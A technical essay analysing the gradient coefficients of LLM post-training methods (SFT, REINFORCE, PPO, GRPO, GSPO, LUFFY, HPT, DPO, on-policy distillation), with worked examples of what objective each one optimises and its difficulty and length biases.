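$$GC=\mathbb{1}_{\text{stable}}\;\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{den}}}\;\hat A .$$

The table gives the denominators and advantages that Lv and colleagues list, with the coefficient that follows from them.

| Method | Denominator | Advantage | Gradient coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | $\pi_\theta$ | 1 | 1 |
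| REINFORCE | $\pi_\theta$ | +1 or −1 | +1 or −1 |
| PPO | $\pi_{\text{old}}$ | from the value model | mask × $\rho_t A_t$ |
| GRPO | $\pi_{\text{old}}$ | normalized group reward | mask × $\rho_t\hat A$ |
| GSPO | $\pi_\theta\,(\pi_{\text{old}}/\pi_\theta)^{1/\lvert o\rvert}$ | as in GRPO | mask × $(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}})^{1/\lvert o\rvert}\hat A$ |
| LUFFY, on demonstrations | 1 | normalized over samples and demonstrations | $\pi_\theta\,\hat A$ × reshaping factor |

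GSPO (group sequence policy optimization) is a variant of GRPO that corrects each answer with a single importance ratio. This ratio is the geometric mean of the answer's token ratios, so a thousand token ratios of 1.01 give 1.01, while their product would be about 21,000.

LUFFY adds demonstrations to GRPO's group of sampled answers and scores them together. The probability that a demonstration's writer would produce it is unknown, so LUFFY sets the denominator of the importance ratio to 1, which leaves the token's probability under the current model in the coefficient. A demonstration token with probability 0.01 has a coefficient of $0.01\hat A$ before reshaping, whereas SFT would give it 1. LUFFY's reshaping factor changes how strongly the coefficient depends on the token's probability. Lv and colleagues concede that a constant denominator assumes demonstrations are spread evenly over all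 possible answers, which no real data set achieves.

### The derivation from one objective

Lv and colleagues start from an objective that rewards success and also keeps the model close to the demonstrations:

$$J_\mu(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_\theta}[r(q,o)]-\mu\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\beta\,\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

Here $\pi_\beta$ is the distribution of the demonstrations, and $\mu\geq0$ sets how much they matter. The log-derivative trick handles the reward. In the KL term only $-\log\pi_\theta$ depends on the parameters, so

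$$\nabla_\theta J_\mu=\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big]+\mu\,\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_\beta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big].$$

The two averages run over different answers. To merge them, write both as sums over all possible answers and replace $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ with $\nabla\pi_\theta/\pi_\theta$:

$$\nabla_\theta J_\mu=\sum_o\Big(r+\mu\,\frac{\pi_\beta}{\pi_\theta}\Big)\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta .$$

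Multiplying and dividing each term by $\pi_{\text{den}}$ turns the sum back into an average:

$$\nabla_\theta J_\mu=\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_{\text{den}}}\Big[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{den}}}\Big(r+\mu\,\frac{\pi_\beta}{\pi_\theta}\Big)\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta\Big].$$

The bracket is the unified advantage. The identity is exact for any $\pi_{\text{den}}$ that gives every possible answer some probability.

This derivation does not account for several things in the table. Lv and colleagues add the mask afterwards. The derivation uses the probabilities of whole answers, while PPO and GRPO use a separate ratio for each token. LUFFY's row also makes sense only token by token, because the probability of a complete thousand-token answer is practically zero and would reduce the update to almost nothing.

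The value of $\mu$ also differs between methods. Reinforcement learning without demonstrations sets it to zero, while SFT drops the reward and keeps only the KL term. "A common objective" therefore means a family of objectives, with pure SFT and pure reinforcement learning at opposite ends.

### The missing data source

In the derived formula, $\pi_{\text{den}}$ appears both in the denominator and as the distribution the answers come from. The two must be the same distribution, or the multiplication and division no longer cancel.

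The SFT row breaks this rule. It has the current model in the denominator and an advantage of 1, but SFT trains on demonstrations. Applying the formula to this row as written would mean sampling answers from the current model and giving each a coefficient of 1, which makes the expected gradient zero.

A consistent row for SFT would put $\pi_\beta$ in the denominator, take the answers from the demonstrations, and set the advantage to $\mu\,\pi_\beta/\pi_\theta$. The unknown $\pi_\beta$ then cancels, leaving the SFT gradient $\mu\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ for each demonstration. Lv and colleagues name $\pi_\beta$ as the denominator for SFT in the text of their derivation, but their table has $\pi_\theta$.

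The coefficient in the table is still correct for a demonstration, because differentiating the SFT loss directly gives $\nabla\pi_\theta/\pi_\theta$. But the SFT row doesn't show that the answer is a demonstration. Its denominator, advantage and coefficient are the same as those for REINFORCE on a correct answer. In *DeepSeekMath* the two methods would differ in the data-source column. Lv and colleagues describe the choice of data as a step before the calculation, but it is not one of their four factors.

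A misprint in their appendix is a stronger form of the same mistake. When they add a second KL penalty to the objective, they print the demonstration term as $\mu\,\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_\theta}[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta]$, with outputs sampled from the model instead of $\pi_\beta$. That expectation is zero by a lemma in the same appendix, so the equation, taken literally, removes SFT from training.

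### Whether the two gradients conflict

Lv and colleagues conclude that SFT and reinforcement learning can be trained "jointly within one loss without intrinsic conflict". Their derivation shows only that the two objectives can be added, which is true of any two objectives, including ones that conflict completely, such as an objective and its negative.

SFT and reinforcement learning can push a model in opposite directions even on a prompt with only one right and one wrong answer. Suppose the model answers correctly with probability $p=0.9$, and 80% of the demonstrations are correct. Let the model's only parameter be $z$, the right answer's logit minus the wrong answer's. The expected reward has gradient $p(1-p)=0.09$, so reinforcement learning raises $z$, while the SFT gradient is $0.8-p=-0.1$, so SFT lowers it.

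With $\mu=1$ the sum is −0.01, so training on the common objective makes this model less accurate, and $p$ settles at $\sqrt{0.8}\approx0.894$. With $\mu=0.1$, $p$ settles at about 0.98. The combined objective is well defined, but its optimum is a compromise between 0.8 and 1.

If every demonstration is correct, a model that copies them perfectly also earns the full reward, so the same model maximizes both objectives. Before training reaches that model, the two gradients can still oppose each other. For example, if both A and B are correct in the three-token model with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the reward gradient on the logits is $(0.06,\ 0.03,\ -0.09)$. A demonstration of B gives the SFT gradient $(-0.6,\ 0.7,\ -0.1)$. Their inner product is −0.006, so a sufficiently small SFT step on this correct demonstration lowers the success rate. The step takes probability from A, which is also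 correct, and moves a little of it to C, which is incorrect.

Such conflicts may be rare or small. But whether SFT helps or hinders reinforcement learning depends on the demonstrations and the current model, so it cannot be predicted from the common objective alone.

### HPT and what its results support

Lv and colleagues test their view with hybrid post-training (HPT), which uses either SFT or reinforcement learning on each prompt. The model samples eight answers, and a rule checks them. If the share of correct answers is above a threshold $\gamma$, HPT trains the model on the eight answers with a version of GRPO. Otherwise it trains the model on a demonstration for that prompt with SFT.

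For the Qwen models, the threshold $\gamma$ is zero, so HPT uses the demonstration only when all eight answers are wrong. GRPO learns nothing from such a group because every reward equals the group average, which makes every advantage zero. HPT therefore amounts to GRPO with SFT added on the prompts where every answer is wrong.

The amount of SFT falls automatically as the model improves. At success rate $p$, all eight answers fail with probability $(1-p)^8$, so training uses a demonstration 66% of the time at $p=0.05$ and 6% at $p=0.3$.

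Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, and tested it on six mathematics benchmarks. They also used two benchmarks outside the training domain, ARC-c and GPQA-Diamond. The averages, in per cent, are:

| Training | Mathematics | Outside the domain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3 | 29.6 |
| GRPO | 43.1 | 58.8 |
| SFT | 44.5 | 46.4 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 46.5 | 49.3 |
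| LUFFY | 49.8 | 60.1 |
| HPT | 52.7 | 62.3 |

HPT has the highest average score, but SFT alone scores higher on AIME 2025, a 30-problem competition (22.8 versus 21.9). The results have no error margins.

The threshold experiment used the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. A higher threshold $\gamma$ replaces reinforcement learning with SFT on prompts where some sampled answers were correct. At a success rate of 0.3, for example, the rule chooses SFT 55% of the time with $\gamma=2/8$. The extra SFT did not help this model. HPT averaged 41.9 with $\gamma=0$, 38.7 with $\gamma=1/8$ and 39.0 with $\gamma=2/8$. Lv and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 2/8 for Llama-3.1-8B, which is weaker on these benchmarks.

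Replacing SFT with LUFFY's update for the demonstrations lowered the 1.5B model's average score from 41.9 to 38.1, and a mixture of both reached 40.3. One possible reason is that LUFFY gives smaller coefficients to unlikely demonstration tokens, which contain most of what the model doesn't yet know. The experiment does not isolate the effect of these smaller coefficients.

These gains support the switching rule far more than the theory. The derivation uses one fixed $\mu$, while HPT in effect changes $\mu$ from prompt to prompt and over time, and the common objective does not determine when to switch. Lv and colleagues argue that, given enough data and the right assumptions about its distribution, every estimator in their table should improve the common objective. That claim does not rank the estimators, so it would have been equally consistent with LUFFY performing best.

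The rule doesn't depend on the theory either. In *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance*, Yan, Schwing and Wang (2026) describe SuperRL, a method from a few months before HPT, as functionally identical to HPT in their setting. They also report results for a fixed-weight sum of SFT and reinforcement learning on the full data set, which is closer to the common objective. With the 1.5B model, it averaged 37.3, compared with 39.8 for reinforcement learning alone.

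That 39.8 also matters for judging the size of HPT's advantage. Yan and colleagues found reinforcement learning a much stronger baseline than earlier papers had reported, once they raised its learning rate from $10^{-6}$ to $5\times10^{-6}$. Their baseline averages 36.9 on the five benchmarks that the two papers share. On the same five, Lv and colleagues report averages of 32.0 for GRPO and 40.0 for HPT. The comparison is rough because the training and test settings differ, but better tuning may close a good part of the gap between GRPO and HPT.

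Yan and colleagues reran HPT, which expects a demonstration for every prompt, on the 1.5B model with only 128 demonstrations. It scored 38.8, about level with reinforcement learning alone. When they also applied reinforcement learning to the 128 demonstrated problems, HPT fell to 32.0, and accuracy on the training problems dropped abruptly partway through. They hypothesize that SFT conflicted with a model that reinforcement learning had already overfitted to those problems. If so, the conflict in the small examples above also occurs in real training.

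### Adding DPO

The table by Lv and colleagues has no row for DPO. Yan and colleagues add one that puts $\pi_\theta$ in the denominator and uses the correct coefficient of original DPO, $\pm\beta\,\sigma(-h)$, as the advantage.

FEST, the paper's own method, applies this row with a demonstration as the preferred answer and a fresh sample from the model as the rejected one. DPO's gradient then splits into SFT with weight $\beta\,\sigma(-h)$ and REINFORCE with the negative reward $-\beta\,\sigma(-h)$. The denominator again contains only the current model, although half of the answers come from people or another model.

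Combining this DPO gradient with GRPO revealed a difference in scale that the table does not show. DPO sums over the tokens of a long answer, while GRPO averages over them. Yan and colleagues measured DPO gradient norms between 10 and 100, and GRPO gradient norms below 0.1. In a second version of FEST, they therefore kept the weighted SFT and replaced the REINFORCE part with a clipped, token-level GRPO update. The two versions averaged 42.0 and 42.4 with 128 demonstrations.

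Long answers also reverse the usual effect of $\beta$. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two answers' summed log-probability changes, so that the coefficient is $\beta/(1+e^{\beta\Delta})$. At $\Delta=100$, the coefficient is 0.0000045 for $\beta=0.1$ and 0.0027 for $\beta=0.01$, about 600 times as large. Yan and colleagues calculate that a tenfold cut in $\beta$ starts to increase the coefficient at $\beta\Delta\approx2.56$, but they approximate both coefficients by an exponential. Solving the exact equation gives about 3.12.

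Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *LaViDa-R1*, use a simpler formula that keeps the data source separate. They train a diffusion language model, which starts from a fully masked text and fills in its tokens over several steps. Their objective is

$$J=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N A_i\log\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q_i),$$

and a method consists of a source for the pairs $(q_i,o_i)$ and a rule for the weights $A_i$. Online DPO samples a group of answers, pairs the best with the worst, the second best with the second worst and so on, and assigns $\pm\beta\,\sigma(-h)$. SLiC, a related preference method, assigns +1 and −1 until the preferred answer's log-probability leads by a set margin, and 0 after that.

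Li and colleagues also derive a version of DPO for unreliable preference labels. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong, the weight on the preferred answer simplifies to $\beta(\sigma(-h)-\varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the weight turns negative once $h$ exceeds 2.2, so training starts to weaken a preference that is stronger than the labels justify.

When methods train on the same answers, combining them means adding their weights. LaViDa-R1 averages GRPO's advantage with a weight of 1 on the best answer in the group and 0 on the rest. For the four answers in the earlier example, this changes GRPO's weights from 1.73 and −0.58 to 1.37 and −0.29. The correct answer's weight is then 4.7 times as large in magnitude as a wrong answer's, up from three times. The model also trains on SFT data, which replace a KL penalty.

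If no answer in the group is good enough, LaViDa-R1 can insert the true final answer into a masked text and let the model fill in the reasoning. That reasoning is conditioned on the answer, so the result is not a sample from $\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid q)$. Giving it a GRPO advantage without an importance ratio may be useful in practice, but the resulting update is not an exact policy gradient.

### KL penalties and on-policy distillation

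Another way to unify the methods is to put a KL penalty into the reward. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), writes most post-training as maximizing $\mathbb{E}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Differentiating gives an answer the coefficient

$$r-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(o\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o\mid q)} .$$

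The derivative of the logarithm itself averages to zero, as does a constant baseline's contribution to the gradient. Jiang and colleagues infer that training with both SFT and reinforcement learning "ultimately collapses to the RL objective". This inference depends on treating SFT as reinforcement learning with an inverse-probability reward, which changes as the model changes.

The KL term in GRPO looks similar but behaves differently. Its coefficient is $\beta(x-1)$, with $x=\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$, where the formula above would give $\beta\log x$. For a token at a hundredth of its reference probability and $\beta=0.04$, GRPO adds 3.96 and the logarithm adds 0.18. The expected gradients differ too. Averaged over tokens from the current model in a given context, GRPO's term is

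$$\beta\sum_v\pi_\theta(v)\Big(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v)}{\pi_\theta(v)}-1\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(v)=\beta\sum_v\pi_{\text{ref}}(v)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(v).$$

The right-hand side is an SFT gradient with the reference model as the source of the demonstrations. So although GRPO's penalty estimates $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$, its gradient at the first update after sampling reduces $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi_\theta)$ in each sampled context. GRPO with this penalty is therefore close to the common objective of Lv and colleagues, with $\mu=\beta$ and the reference model in place of the human writer.

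The logarithmic coefficient leads to on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own answers and a stronger teacher model evaluates every token. Set the reward to zero and $\beta$ to 1, and replace the reference model with the teacher $\pi_T$. The objective is then to minimize $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_T)$. A token cannot affect what came before it, so the exact coefficient for token $t$ is

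$$\sum_{l\geq t}\big[\log\pi_T(o_l\mid q,o_{<l})-\log\pi_\theta(o_l\mid q,o_{<l})\big].$$

Keeping only the term for the current token gives the simpler coefficient $\log\pi_T(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})$. It brings the model closer to the teacher in each context the model reaches, but doesn't account for how a token changes later contexts.

Suppose the model gives a token probability 0.3. The simpler coefficient is +0.69 if the teacher gives it 0.6, and −2.30 if the teacher gives it 0.03. Distillation can therefore raise the probability of some tokens in an answer and lower that of others without a value model. It also provides a signal when every sampled answer is wrong, as long as the teacher's probabilities differ from the model's. However, the objective rewards agreement with the teacher even when the teacher is wrong.

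On-policy distillation and SFT on the teacher's answers both move the model towards the teacher, but SFT reduces $\mathrm{KL}(\text{teacher} \,\|\, \text{model})$ while distillation reduces $\mathrm{KL}(\text{model} \,\|\, \text{teacher})$. In the three-token model, suppose the teacher's probabilities are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. SFT on the teacher's tokens has the expected logit gradient $(-0.30,\ 0.30,\ 0)$, and distillation on the model's own tokens has $(-0.29,\ 0.27,\ 0.02)$. The gradients nearly agree because the two distributions overlap heavily. They would differ more if the teacher often used tokens that the model rarely samples.

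### Likelihood fitting with changing data

*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the data source the main variable. It expresses pretraining, SFT and some forms of reinforcement learning as maximizing the likelihood of answers from a target distribution, which is held fixed during each update. The methods then differ in their target distribution and in how much weight they give each prompt.

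Their main example, MaxRL, gives a wrong answer the coefficient 0 and a correct answer $1/\hat p$, where $\hat p$ is the share of correct answers in the group. In the four-answer example, the correct answer gets 4, so averaging over the group gives one SFT step on that answer. REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 also trains toward the model's own correct answers, but it weights each prompt in proportion to its success rate.

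The common data format of Song and colleagues allows only non-negative weights, so it cannot represent GRPO's coefficient of −0.58 on a wrong answer. For plain REINFORCE, this restriction does not change the average gradient, because the negative coefficients come only from the baseline. But the format excludes updates that depend on negative weights, such as DPO on a fixed set of pairs.

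## What each gradient coefficient optimizes

To find the objective behind a coefficient, average the update over the answers that the model samples. Suppose that a rule marks each answer correct or incorrect, that all answers come from the current model, and that nothing divides the update by an answer's length. The success rate $p$ on a prompt is the total probability of its correct answers. The log-derivative trick then gives the average log-probability gradient of the correct answers, $s_+$, and of the wrong ones, $s_-$:

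$$s_+=\frac{\nabla_\theta p}{p},\qquad s_-=-\frac{\nabla_\theta p}{1-p}.$$

The two averages point in exactly opposite directions. If a method gives every correct answer the coefficient $a$ and every wrong answer the coefficient $c$, its expected update is

$$p\,a\,s_+ +(1-p)\,c\,s_- =(a-c)\,\nabla_\theta p .$$

Only the gap $a-c$ matters. If the gap depends on $p$, the method climbs a function $h(p)$ whose slope is $h'(p)=a-c$. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, use this gap to work out what several popular methods maximize:

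| Method | Correct | Wrong | Objective | Weight at $p=0.1$ | at 0.5 | at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online rejection sampling, averaged over all samples | $1$ | $0$ | $p$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| REINFORCE with baseline $p$ | $1-p$ | $-p$ | $p$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Online rejection sampling, averaged over accepted answers | $1/p$ | $0$ | $\log p$ | 10 | 2 | 1.1 |
| GRPO, large groups | $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ | $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ | $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ | 3.3 | 2 | 3.3 |

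The weight is the gap. It measures how much a small gain in the success rate on that prompt adds to the objective.

### Penalizing wrong answers

A baseline lowers the coefficients for correct and wrong answers by the same amount, so the gap between them stays at 1. Online rejection sampling and REINFORCE with a baseline therefore have the same expected update, although only REINFORCE seems to penalize wrong answers. Even with a baseline of 1, where correct answers get 0 and wrong answers get −1, the expected update is still $\nabla_\theta p$. The model then trains only on its mistakes, but the probabilities of correct and wrong answers add up to 1, so lowering one raises the other.

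The two methods agree only on average over many groups of samples. When all eight answers to a prompt are correct, for example, rejection sampling trains on all eight, while REINFORCE with the group's average reward as its baseline makes no update. Even averaged over many groups, this baseline shrinks the gap slightly, because it includes the reward of the answer being scored. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that the factor is $(G-1)/G$ for a group of $G$ answers, or 7/8 for groups of eight. A slightly higher learning rate makes up for it.

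The two methods also differ in gradient noise. If correct and wrong answers have log-probability gradients of similar length, the noise depends on the mean square of the coefficient, which is $p$ for rejection sampling and $p(1-p)$ for REINFORCE with baseline $p$. The baseline reduces the mean square from 0.9 to 0.09 at $p=0.9$, but only from 0.1 to 0.09 at $p=0.1$.

A baseline can even add noise. For example, if a model has one logit and two possible answers, and the correct answer has probability 0.9, the wrong answer's gradient is nine times as long as the correct answer's. Rejection sampling gives the wrong answer a coefficient of 0. Subtracting the baseline changes this to −0.9 and raises the variance of the update from 0.0009 to 0.0576.

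### Objectives that weight prompts by difficulty

Rejection sampling appears twice in the table because its objective depends on how the accepted answers are averaged. Suppose a batch contains one prompt with seven correct answers out of eight and another with only one. Fine-tuning on all eight accepted answers together gives the easier prompt seven times as many training answers, which corresponds to the objective $p$. Averaging over each prompt's accepted answers first gives both prompts equal weight. The expected update for a prompt is then $s_+=\nabla_\theta p/p$, the gradient of $\log p$.

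Davis and Recht point out that sampling until a fixed number of correct answers has appeared gives this gradient exactly. This can take a lot of computation, since at $p=0.01$ each accepted answer takes 100 samples on average.

When a problem has one correct final answer, *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats that answer as a label and the reasoning before it as a hidden step. Maximizing $\log p$ is then like ordinary supervised learning, which maximizes the log-probability of the correct label. Davis and Recht see no such interpretation of the logarithm when several answers count as correct. The two positions are compatible, since many chains of reasoning can lead to the same label.

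GRPO divides the centred reward by the standard deviation, which for large groups is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The gap between the coefficients for correct and incorrect responses becomes $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the objective is $2\arcsin\sqrt p$, whose derivative is that gap. Bay and Yearick credit this result to Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng. Davis and Recht also derive it. Dividing by the variance instead would make the objective the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, with weights of 11.1, 4 and 11.1 at $p = 0.1$, $0.5$ and $0.9$.

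*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls GRPO's uneven weights a "question-level difficulty bias", because very easy and very hard questions count for more than those in the middle. The paper's variant, Dr. GRPO, omits the standard deviation and so returns to the objective $p$. (The appendix includes the standard deviation in its formula for the unbiased advantage, but the appendix's conclusion and the main text leave it out.) *DeepSeek-V3.2*, a later report from GRPO's developers, also defines the advantage as the reward minus the group's average.

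Whether the uneven weights are a defect depends on the goal. An update might raise the success rate on one prompt from 10% to 11% and lower it on another from 50% to 48.5%. Average accuracy would fall, but the sums of $\log p$ and of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ over the two prompts would both rise. Someone who wants the highest average accuracy should reject this update, while someone who cares more about problems that the model rarely solves might accept it.

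Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to $p$ itself. They compare choosing between GRPO and REINFORCE to choosing between two standard classification losses, neither of which is best for every task. With a single prompt, or with a model flexible enough to solve every prompt, all the objectives have the same maximum. The weights matter when prompts compete for the same parameters or when training stops early.

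Their analysis also works in reverse. One can choose a smooth objective $h$ and set the gap between the two coefficients to $h'(s/(G-1))$, where $s$ is the number of correct answers among the other $G-1$ in the group. The resulting objective approaches $h$ as $G$ grows.

### What finite groups change

The weights for GRPO and for $\log p$ assume that the group reveals the true success rate. With eight answers, the exact expected weights are smaller. GRPO's weight shrinks least on prompts of medium difficulty, while the weight for $\log p$ shrinks noticeably only on hard prompts:

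| Groups of eight | $p=0.1$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward minus group average | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Average over accepted answers | 5.7 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| GRPO | 2.3 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Share of groups in which all answers agree | 43% | 0.8% | 43% |

When all $G$ answers are wrong, none of these methods produces an update. When all are correct, the average over accepted answers still produces one, but GRPO does not. A group's answers are all correct or all wrong with probability $p^G+(1-p)^G$. Such groups are most common when $p$ is near 0 or 1, which is where the large-group formula gives GRPO its largest weights.

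A finite group size therefore limits the weight. As $p$ approaches zero, GRPO's weight approaches $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 2.6 for groups of eight answers and 7.9 for groups of 64. With groups of two or three, the weight doesn't depend on $p$ at all, so GRPO maximizes $p$ and has no difficulty bias.

For the average over accepted answers, the weight cannot exceed $G$. Davis and Recht's formula for its finite-group objective simplifies to

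$$h_G(p)=\sum_{k=1}^{G}\frac{1-(1-p)^k}{k}.$$

Each numerator is pass@$k$, the probability of at least one correct answer in $k$ attempts. The objective is $p$ for a single sample, and larger groups also reward solving a problem within several attempts.

Bay and Yearick also give an exact formula for one group. If $k$ of $G$ answers are correct, and $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the average log-probability gradients of the correct and wrong answers in that group, GRPO's update is

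$$g=\sigma(\bar s_+-\bar s_-),\qquad \sigma=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}.$$

In the earlier example with one correct answer out of four, $\sigma$ is 0.433, which equals the correct answer's coefficient (1.73) divided by the number of samples (4).

Dr. GRPO omits the division by the standard deviation, so its factor is $\sigma^2$ instead of $\sigma$. In a group of eight answers, $\sigma$ is 0.33 if one answer is correct and 0.5 if four are. The group with one correct answer therefore gets 66% of the evenly split group's factor under GRPO and 44% under Dr. GRPO. GRPO gives prompts with very high or very low success rates relatively more influence than Dr. GRPO does, but an evenly split group has the largest factor under both.

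Bay and Yearick go further and call $\sigma$ the size of the update. This is true in their one-logit model, where $\bar s_+-\bar s_-$ always equals 1. In a language model, the length of that difference varies from group to group, so $\sigma$ is only one of two factors in the update's size.

The practical effect of the difficulty bias can be estimated using Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with success rates from 64 attempts each by Llama-3.1-8B. In the large-group limit, prompts with success rates below 10% or above 90% account for 13.9% of the total gradient under Dr. GRPO and 24.7% under GRPO. In a simulation with groups of eight, the shares are 14.3% under Dr. GRPO and 17.0% under GRPO, so most of the bias disappears at that group size.

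Silent groups have the larger effect on this collection. Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of prompts would give GRPO no gradient with groups of eight, and 17% with groups of 64. They describe 11.2% as silent at any group size, because Llama solved these problems either never or every time. That figure is probably too high. If Llama's true success rate on a problem is 1%, it has a 53% chance of failing 64 times in a row, but a larger group would sometimes contain a correct answer.

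DAPO, another variant of GRPO, discards silent groups and samples more prompts until the batch is full. A silent group contributes nothing to GRPO's update, so replacing it with groups from the same pool of prompts makes the average step larger without changing its direction or the objective. Resampling each silent prompt until its answers get different rewards would change the objective, by giving more weight to prompts the model almost always or almost never gets right. Bay and Yearick's simulation seems to resample this way for DAPO, since it trains on every prompt at every step.

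The simulation gives each of 6,000 prompts its own logit. After 150 steps, the prompts that were hardest at the start reached an average success rate of 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 under Dr. GRPO. Unless the learning rates compensate, part of this difference comes from faster training, because $\sigma$ is never above 0.5 and GRPO's factor is therefore at least twice Dr. GRPO's in every mixed group. Giving each prompt its own logit also rules out competition between prompts.

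### The length bias

Dividing by an answer's length has a different effect, because it makes the objective depend on more than $p$. Treat the baseline $b$ as a fixed number during the update. A coefficient of $(r-b)/|o|$ on every token is then ordinary REINFORCE with a new reward,

$$r'(q,o)=\frac{r(q,o)-b}{|o|}.$$

Suppose $b=0.25$. A correct answer scores 0.0075 if it has 100 tokens and 0.00075 if it has 1,000. A wrong answer scores −0.0025 at 100 tokens and −0.00025 at 1,000. Training therefore favors shorter correct answers and longer wrong ones, which is the length bias that Liu and colleagues identify in GRPO. Dr. GRPO divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed, instead of the answer's length.

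The bias is older than GRPO. Liu and colleagues examined five open-source PPO implementations and found that all five divide the loss by the length of the answer, although the PPO objective does not. They suspect the practice comes from pretraining, where dividing by length is harmless because every sequence has the same length.

The Dr. GRPO paper compares its method with GRPO by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems with each. Answers grew longer under both methods as rewards rose. Under GRPO they kept growing after rewards levelled off, and on the test problems Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's. These results fit the algebra and mean that growth in answer length is weak evidence of better reasoning. However, Dr. GRPO removes both the division by length and the division by the standard deviation, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dividing by length.

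Other papers disagree about how strong the bias is. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) considers it minor in GRPO, where the contributions of correct and wrong answers roughly balance, and more serious in GSPO. The balance is exact if all answers have the same length, because a share $p$ of the samples is correct with an advantage of $1-p$, and a share $1-p$ is wrong with an advantage of $-p$. The paper also claims that high accuracy leads to shorter answers and low accuracy to longer ones, but the balance holds at every success rate. Nor does the balance remove the bias, which still pushes correct answers to be shorter and wrong ones to be longer.

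*RL in Name Only?* (2025) attributes the effect largely to the incorrect answers. In its experiments, fine-tuning on both correct and incorrect answers produced longer outputs than fine-tuning on correct ones alone.

The starting model matters too. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found GRPO unstable on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. That model's answers to the same prompt varied widely in length, and its wrong answers became much longer than its correct ones. Training was stable on a model of similar size that had already learned from a reasoning model's answers and whose own answers were more uniform in length. When lengths are uniform, the factor $1/|o|$ is nearly the same for every answer to a prompt, so most of the bias within that prompt disappears.

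*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) still divides by length in its objective but omits the standard deviation. It also adds a penalty for long answers to the reward for reasoning tasks.

### The direction of GRPO's KL penalty

On fresh samples, GRPO's KL coefficient $\beta(x-1)$, with $x=\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$, has the same average effect as SFT on the reference model's tokens. It therefore reduces $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi_\theta)$, although GRPO's objective is written with $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$.

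Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, reported this a year after *DeepSeekMath* and said it was unclear whether the designers had intended it. They call this second divergence "reverse KL", while most other papers on the subject call it "forward KL".

The mismatch arises because a good estimate of a quantity need not have the right gradient. For any estimate $k$ computed from a sampled token, the product rule gives

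$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[k]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta k\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[k\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big].$$

The last term exists because changing the parameters also changes which tokens the model samples. Software that differentiates the estimate on tokens already sampled computes only the term with $\nabla_\theta k$. For GRPO's estimate, $k=x-\log x-1$, the two terms have coefficients $1-x$ and $x-\log x-1$, which add up to $-\log x$. The objective subtracts the penalty with weight $\beta$, so the penalty should contribute $\beta\log x$ to the gradient coefficient, but GRPO includes only the part from $1-x$, which is $\beta(x-1)$.

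*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) warns that this problem affects most KL estimates used as losses. The simplest estimate, $-\log x$, has the correct average value, but its derivative on sampled tokens averages to zero, so using it as a loss adds noise and no penalty.

The two directions differ most for tokens whose probability training has reduced to almost zero. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and training has lowered the probability of one from 0.5 to 0.001. Before multiplying by $\beta$, GRPO's penalty pushes that token's logit back up with an average gradient of magnitude 0.499, compared with 0.007 for the named penalty. GRPO's gradient is also very noisy, because it comes from a token that appears once in a thousand samples.

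Vojnovic and Yun also solve for the policies at which GRPO stops changing, treating each answer as a single choice and ignoring clipping. If $A(o)$ is an answer's expected advantage, then

$$\pi_\theta(o\mid q)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o\mid q)}{1-A(o)/\beta}.$$

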